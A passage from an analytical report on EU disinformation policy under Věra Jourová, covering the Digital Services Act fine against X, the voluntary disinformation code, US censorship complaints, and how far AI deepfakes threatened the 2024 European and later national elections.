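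In the latest decision to follow from the fine, on 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising record and give eligible researchers free access to public data. The Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators advise the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient as a whole, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would have the changes audited. The Commission responded by clarifying several points for X to consider, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit.

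X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. The department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would leave the matter to the court, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Grok case still had no outcome in early December.

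The Commission only partly fulfilled Jourová's promise of vigorous and urgent scrutiny. It opened its case less than four months after X's duties began, but took two years to impose a penalty, which did not settle the question of disinformation.

### The code becomes part of the DSA

The disinformation code became a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Joining remains voluntary. The main change for very large platforms is that their annual DSA audit must also cover the commitments they chose. Science Feedback wants auditors to use the SIMODS measurements as benchmarks so they can compare what a platform reports with what its users see.

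Under the DSA's recitals, the Commission may also consider a platform's refusal, without proper explanation, to join a code when it judges whether the platform has broken the law, though the refusal is not itself a breach.

Because auditors check only the commitments a company has accepted, the conversion gave companies a reason to accept fewer. In January 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Commission that Google would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before the conversion took effect. Google thus avoided one of the code's central duties while remaining a signatory, whereas X had left the code openly and drawn a public rebuke.

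### Too weak to bind anyone

Google's withdrawal supports the complaint that companies can leave a voluntary code as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Outside checks on the companies that stayed were also slow to arrive. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) was the first study to investigate whether Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had met their reporting obligations under the 2022 code. It appeared about a year and a half after the reports, long after Twitter had left the code. In its larger follow-up to the pilot, TrustLab (2024) found that platforms had taken no action on 95% of the posts it identified as misinformation. That figure calls for some caution because the code never required platforms to label or remove every misleading post.

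Jourová replied that the law would bind companies where the code did not. This only works if the Commission enforces the law. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who directs the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, doubts that it is willing to, and argues in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that X has no reason to fear the DSA "as long as the Commission is afraid of enforcing it". In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that if the Commission cannot secure real consequences for sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal, it will hardly manage with disinformation, where people disagree about what counts as harmful. She also found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports, so a legal duty to assess risks can suffer from the same selective reporting as a voluntary code.

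The July 2026 plan is some evidence against this pessimism, because X agreed to open its data to researchers after being fined, which no voluntary commitment had achieved. The plan does not yet resolve Alaphilippe's doubt about enforcement against disinformation itself.

### Censorship by indirect means

Other critics think the code binds companies far too much. The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee attacked the DSA as a censorship law in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025). It extended the charge to the voluntary codes in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), using subpoenaed company documents. The committee argues that officials cannot lawfully ban true or merely contested statements, so they press platforms to change their own rules instead. It argues that these changes also restrict Americans' speech, since most platforms apply one set of rules worldwide.

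The 2026 report connects Jourová personally with two episodes. In October 2020, Commission staff, with the approval of Jourová and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked platforms how they planned to update their terms of service or moderation practices before Covid-19 vaccines arrived. In April 2021, Jourová met with TikTok, and the committee cites the record of that meeting for its claim that officials meant the codes to "fill [the] regulatory gap" until there was binding law.

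Neither episode shows Jourová ordering a company to delete anything. The second reveals little, since the Commission had published its plan to back the code with the DSA four months earlier. The vaccine question is more revealing because it concerned what content platforms would promote or demote, much of it lawful, and came from officials who were preparing legislation on those platforms. A company could easily take it as a request.

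Some of the committee's evidence about other officials is stronger. In December 2022 Commission staff asked signatories of the code to check an American documentary about vaccines and explain in writing why it was still available. YouTube replied that it had removed the film. In an internal email of 22 June 2023, Google staff wrote that the company did not "really have a choice" about joining such initiatives, and that agendas were set under "(strong) impetus" from the Commission. This was less than three weeks after Jourová promised Twitter urgent scrutiny for leaving. The staff did not cite her warning as a reason, but their email shows that at least one large signatory did not regard the code as voluntary.

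The Commission fined X for three breaches, which concern a misleading badge, an advertising record and access to data. X could correct all of them without deleting a post, so the committee goes too far when it calls the fine the culmination of a campaign to suppress disfavoured opinions. US Vice President JD Vance had made a similar charge before the Commission announced the decision, writing that X faced a fine "for not engaging in censorship" (Euronews, 2025).

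In *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, House Judiciary Democrats replied to the 2025 report by arguing that the DSA makes companies remove illegal content, much as American law does with child sexual abuse material and copyright violations. This is a fair defence of those removal duties, but it does not answer the objection to the disinformation code, because the code deals largely with lawful content. ARTICLE 19 takes a more useful position in *EU Digital Services Act infringement proceedings against X*, supporting firm enforcement against X while asking the Commission to protect free expression and due process in each investigation.

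X later left the code and Google abandoned its fact-checking commitments, and the Commission fined neither company for doing so, which also weakens the claim that companies had no choice. Officials could still influence what signatories removed, as the YouTube case shows. The public learned of that exchange only because a foreign legislature demanded the emails. Publishing such requests and each company's answer would let outsiders judge whether officials had asked for information or for a deletion.

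## Warnings about AI in the 2024 European elections

On 26 September 2023, Jourová criticised X over its share of disinformation and asked Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok to prepare for elections in Slovakia on 30 September, in Poland on 15 October and across the EU the following June. She spoke mainly about Russia, which she said had a "multimillion-euro weapon of mass manipulation", according to Business Day's *EU calls on tech giants to battle Russian disinformation ahead of polls* (2023). "The Kremlin fights with bombs in Ukraine, but with words everywhere else," she said in a statement quoted by DW. She said less about generative AI, but told the companies that its risks were "particularly high in the context of elections", as Akin reported.

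In late March 2024, as the European elections approached, Jourová warned that a deepfake took only 30 minutes to make and that heavy use of deepfakes could undermine fair elections, according to a paraphrase in Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections*. On 18 April she told a conference in Brussels that an election should be a fair contest "of real people not of the robots". In the same speech she called the EU "filled with foreign interference" and said that Vladimir Putin was gaining allies among political parties, as Brussels Signal's *Russian interference at play ahead of EP vote, warns Jourová* (2024) reported.

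Most of these statements described what could happen, so a quiet election would not prove them wrong. Jourová made a more specific forecast before the June vote, in an article by the Czech agency ČTK that European Newsroom carries in translation. She expected false stories in the last days or hours before the vote, such as claims that the new Parliament would ban traditional cars, or that its members would order a Europe-wide mobilisation and send people to war in Ukraine.

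She was roughly right about the timing. *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a memo that European Commission staff prepared under Jourová's authority, reports on websites that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing disinformation. Commission researchers tracked these sites and found that they published the most articles about the elections in the final two weeks. The peak is weak evidence of a disinformation campaign, since honest newspapers also write most about an election just before it. The mobilisation story fits her warning better. In May, hackers gained access to the Polish Press Agency's website and, without needing AI, posted a false report that Prime Minister Donald Tusk was calling people up to go to Ukraine.

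### The fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia voted, a fabricated recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. In the clip the two talked about buying votes from the Roma minority, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). The fake was crude, with a still picture of the pair and sound so poor that the maker had added subtitles.

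Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the deepfake spread on 28 September. Someone created the video file shortly after 10 a.m. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it on Telegram from a hidden private account. Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it reached far more people. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP began work within the hour and published their finding shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook then flagged the video as false, but it was still on Marček's profile in November.

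Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, won the election, and commentators asked whether a deepfake had decided it. This is unlikely given the size of his lead. His party, Smer, finished about five percentage points, or almost 150,000 votes, ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Each voter who switches between two parties changes the gap by two votes, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people from Šimečka to Fico to account for the whole lead. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. Even if 100,000 views each came from a different voter, about three in four of those voters would have had to switch. Nobody could count the people who received the clip by chain email or private message, but the audience would have to have been many times larger for an effect of this size to be plausible.

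Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls is not evidence that the recording swayed the vote either. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Exit polls are also taken after people vote, so they would already reflect any effect of the recording. De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory to older causes, including years of pro-Kremlin propaganda, historical sympathy for Russia and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues instead that the recording mobilised disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative for lack of data.

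Jourová treated Slovakia as an early example of what Russia might do elsewhere. She called the country fertile terrain for Russian propaganda and its election a test, according to ANSA. After the European elections, bne IntelliNews' *We are in the epicentre of the information war, says Jourova* reported her saying that Moscow had aimed its new tools at Slovakia early. This fairly describes the long propaganda campaign, but investigators could not trace the recording beyond the hidden Telegram account. On the day the recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure victory for Šimečka's party. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities but could not prove a connection.

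The recording is better evidence for Jourová's worry about timing than for her claim about Moscow. Almost ten hours passed between Harabin's post and AFP's finding, and Slovakia's pre-election silence period barred the media from discussing election developments.

### The measures and whom they bound

"We will trigger any measure possible," Jourová said in her April speech. The Commission had few binding ones to trigger.

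| Measure | Date | Addressed to | Legal force in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on inclusive and resilient elections | 12 December 2023 | Mainly member states | None |
| Munich tech accord | February 2024 | AI companies and platforms that signed | None |
| Election guidelines under the DSA | March 2024 | Very large platforms and search engines | Guidance on how to meet binding duties |
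| Code of conduct for the elections | April 2024 | European political parties | None |
| Political advertising regulation | March 2024 | Advertisers, advertising services and publishers | A few provisions only |

The recommendation asked governments to train officials, teach voters about manipulation and share information with one another. Jourová promoted it on a "Democracy Tour" of about half the member states between January and June 2024, meeting election authorities and civil society groups. National governments run elections, so she could apply little pressure beyond visiting in person. She told members of the European Parliament that governments do not appreciate "receiving instructions or advice from Brussels", according to Agence Europe's *DSA, AI Act and transparency register, Věra Jourová takes stock of tools*.

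The guidelines came closest to her labelling request of June 2023. According to DW's *EU asks Facebook, TikTok to identify and label AI deepfakes* (2024), they recommended that the largest platforms clearly label deepfakes and other AI-generated content, promote official information about voting, and reduce the reach and advertising income of content that threatened the election. A platform could choose other measures, but the DSA still required it to reduce risks to elections, and it could be fined if it didn't.

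In the Munich accord, technology companies promised to address the misuse of their generative AI and the spread of deepfakes on their services. X signed it nine months after leaving the disinformation code. The accord carried no penalties and did not require the regular reports to the Commission that X had stopped sending.

All ten European political parties endorsed the code of conduct. They promised not to use deceptive images, audio or video to fake candidates or officials, "with or without artificial intelligence", and the code asked for clear labels on AI content. However, European parties are federations of national parties, which do most of the campaigning, and the code set no penalties for national parties that ignored it.

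Of the five measures, only the political advertising regulation was new binding law, and most of it took effect on 10 October 2025, sixteen months after the vote. It requires political advertisements to carry a notice of who paid for them, requires advertisers to disclose AI systems used for targeting, and restricts foreign sponsors during election periods. Google and Meta both complained of legal uncertainty and stopped selling political advertising in the EU by early October 2025 rather than operate under these rules.

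The platforms' withdrawal from political advertising works only if they recognise a political advertisement when someone submits one. Before Hungary's election of April 2026, Political Capital (2026), a research institute in Budapest, found that AI-generated campaign videos were getting past the platforms' filters and running as paid advertisements. When a platform mistakes a political advertisement for an ordinary one, it does not attach the notice of who paid, so voters get less information than the law intended.

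### The October 2024 memo

Jourová ended her tour by sending the memo to national ministers in October 2024. Its main finding was that nobody had recorded a "major information interference operation capable of disrupting the elections". According to the memo, AI did "not seem to have been used to a large extent". Jourová also said in Luxembourg that month that there had been no major incident, as Fakti's *European Parliament elections withstood waves of disinformation* (2024) reported.

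The memo's best-known figure, from EDMO's *Final Report* (2024), is that AI-generated content made up about 4% of fact-checked disinformation in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in the preceding months. These percentages are shares of the fact-checkers' work. EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024) reports that 34 organisations in EDMO's network published 1,643 fact-checking articles in May 2024, so 4% would be only about 66 articles.

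The figure does not measure how many people saw AI fakes, since a video with a million views and one with a hundred can each lead to a single article. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they can count AI content only when they recognise it. AFP's fact-checker in Slovakia knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated audio. Hostile campaigns can also distort the count. In Operation Overload, pro-Russian accounts sent fake material to 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations to waste their time, which led to more than 250 articles debunking it.

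EU-related disinformation rose to 15% of fact-checks in May, from between 4% and 8% in the year to March, while the AI share barely changed. Unless fact-checkers became worse at spotting AI, most of the increase came from older methods. The Commission's examples include real pictures with false captions and crudely edited photographs and video.

Researchers from three organisations also found 131 pieces of AI-generated content that political parties had shared without a label. They do not know how many they missed, so the number does not measure how common the practice was. Not every item was deceptive, and many of the images simply showed EU flags and institutions. The main users were France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, both associated with a European party that had endorsed the code of conduct. Lega also paid to promote its images, which reached an estimated 3 million Meta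 users. When the Commission surveyed political parties, most reported or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign material, and only one, from the Netherlands, said that it had used AI and labelled the results. The researchers' findings are a good reason not to rely on the parties' answers.

Jourová's speeches about manipulation had not emphasised that chatbots could misinform voters without anyone intending it. In tests by the non-profit Democracy Reporting International and the newsroom Correctiv, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT invented information about the elections, got details about candidates wrong and recommended Telegram channels that did not exist. The tests did not measure how many voters asked such questions or believed the answers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

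### Whether she exaggerated the threat

The European Board for Digital Services reported in July 2024 that EDMO had found no major disinformation incident. Brussels Signal concluded in *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024) that Brussels had "hyped up" the threat.

The Russian interference Jourová warned about was real. Doppelganger, a Kremlin-linked operation, imitated the websites of seven genuine news outlets and also used 47 fake outlets to spread material about the elections. In June 2024 researchers found more than 1,200 posts on X that matched its methods and had over 4 million views. These views do not show that the posts changed anyone's mind.

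The charge is more convincing on AI. Doppelganger's operators used OpenAI's tools, but Meta found that generative AI gave Russian operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". OpenAI likewise saw no meaningful increase in the operations' audiences. Both companies have an interest in playing down the harm done with AI, but their findings are consistent with the fact-checkers' figure, which stayed at 4%.

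De Nadal and Jančárik warn that exaggerated alarm about deepfakes can lead governments to restrict legitimate speech and let politicians present themselves as saviours. They are equally critical of people who dismiss the danger on the grounds that most citizens see little misinformation. In Slovakia, much of the misinformation spread through Telegram, which researchers find hard to monitor, and well-known politicians shared it.

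The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) credits the measures taken by EU institutions and member states with helping the vote run smoothly. Some of the Commission's own evidence suggests otherwise. Under the disinformation code, fact-checkers and civil society groups could send urgent warnings to platforms through a Rapid Response System. They sent 18, and platforms acted on 12. In a larger test, the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita looked at 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had identified as disinformation and found no visible action on 45% of them. Meta acted on about 80%, TikTok on 40%, X on 30% and YouTube, which unlike X had signed the code, on 25%.

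Platforms did not act on nearly half of known falsehoods, so they probably would not have stopped a large number of convincing deepfakes. It is more likely that few people tried to release them. Preparation may have discouraged some people from trying, but nobody has measured that.

Jourová was more cautious in the letter that the European Commission (2024) sent to ministers with the memo. She wrote that the memo "does not show what we don't know yet" and called the operations a "loud and clear alarm bell". She was right that detection was incomplete. However, missing evidence cannot show that the threat was as large as she had feared, and she could have said the same after any quiet election.

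### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Her claim that the risk was growing has held up better. In October 2025, shortly before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake of a news report by the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. *When Artificial Intelligence Enters the Voting Booth* (Strano, 2025) reports that Meta and YouTube removed it. Connolly won. The fake was much closer to what Jourová had feared than anything in the June 2024 memo, because it copied a trusted source, came late in the campaign and could have persuaded Connolly's supporters to stay at home.

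The best-known case in the Netherlands that month involved two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Freedom Party, who ran a Facebook page with AI-generated images of a rival party leader, Frans Timmermans. In Hungary, Political Capital found AI videos with false information, dehumanising content and statements that politicians had never made. Platforms carried these videos without obstruction.

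The Dutch case, like those of Lega and Rassemblement National in 2024, involved domestic politicians. Jourová had concentrated on Russia, although Meta reported already in 2024 that most threats to the European elections on its services were domestic. Governments can sanction a foreign propaganda agency, but national parties have a right to take part in elections, and the party code that Jourová supported depended on their goodwill.

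Jourová's preferred example is Romania, whose constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after reports of online manipulation. In an interview with To Vima, she pointed to thousands of dormant accounts that had suddenly become active there, and warned that Europe had little time to ensure that AI "does not dictate who becomes president or prime minister". Coordinated accounts can promote genuine videos, so the Romanian case supports her warning about manipulated platforms more than her warning about deepfakes. She also said in the interview that the AI Act obliges platforms to be transparent about AI content, although Article 50 puts no such duty on them.

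In a reply to Parliament in March 2026, the European Commission (2026) stood by its 2024 assessment, repeating that no major incident had disrupted the European elections while describing methods of manipulation as "more diverse and sophisticated". These later cases show that convincing fakes of candidates, rare in June 2024, had become a normal part of European campaigns within two years, but none shows that a deepfake changed the result of a national election.

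AI can also influence voters without deepfakes. A chatbot can change people's minds in conversation using true statements, and labelling AI-generated videos does not prevent this.

On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision of the 2024 guidelines. According to its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, platforms would have to keep the label on a deepfake when users share it, quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates, and test their recommendation algorithms for manipulation before every national election. They would also have to report within 30 days of an election on how they had reduced the risks, and publish a version of that report. Like the 2024 text, the draft applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, so it would place no new duty on the parties that make the images.
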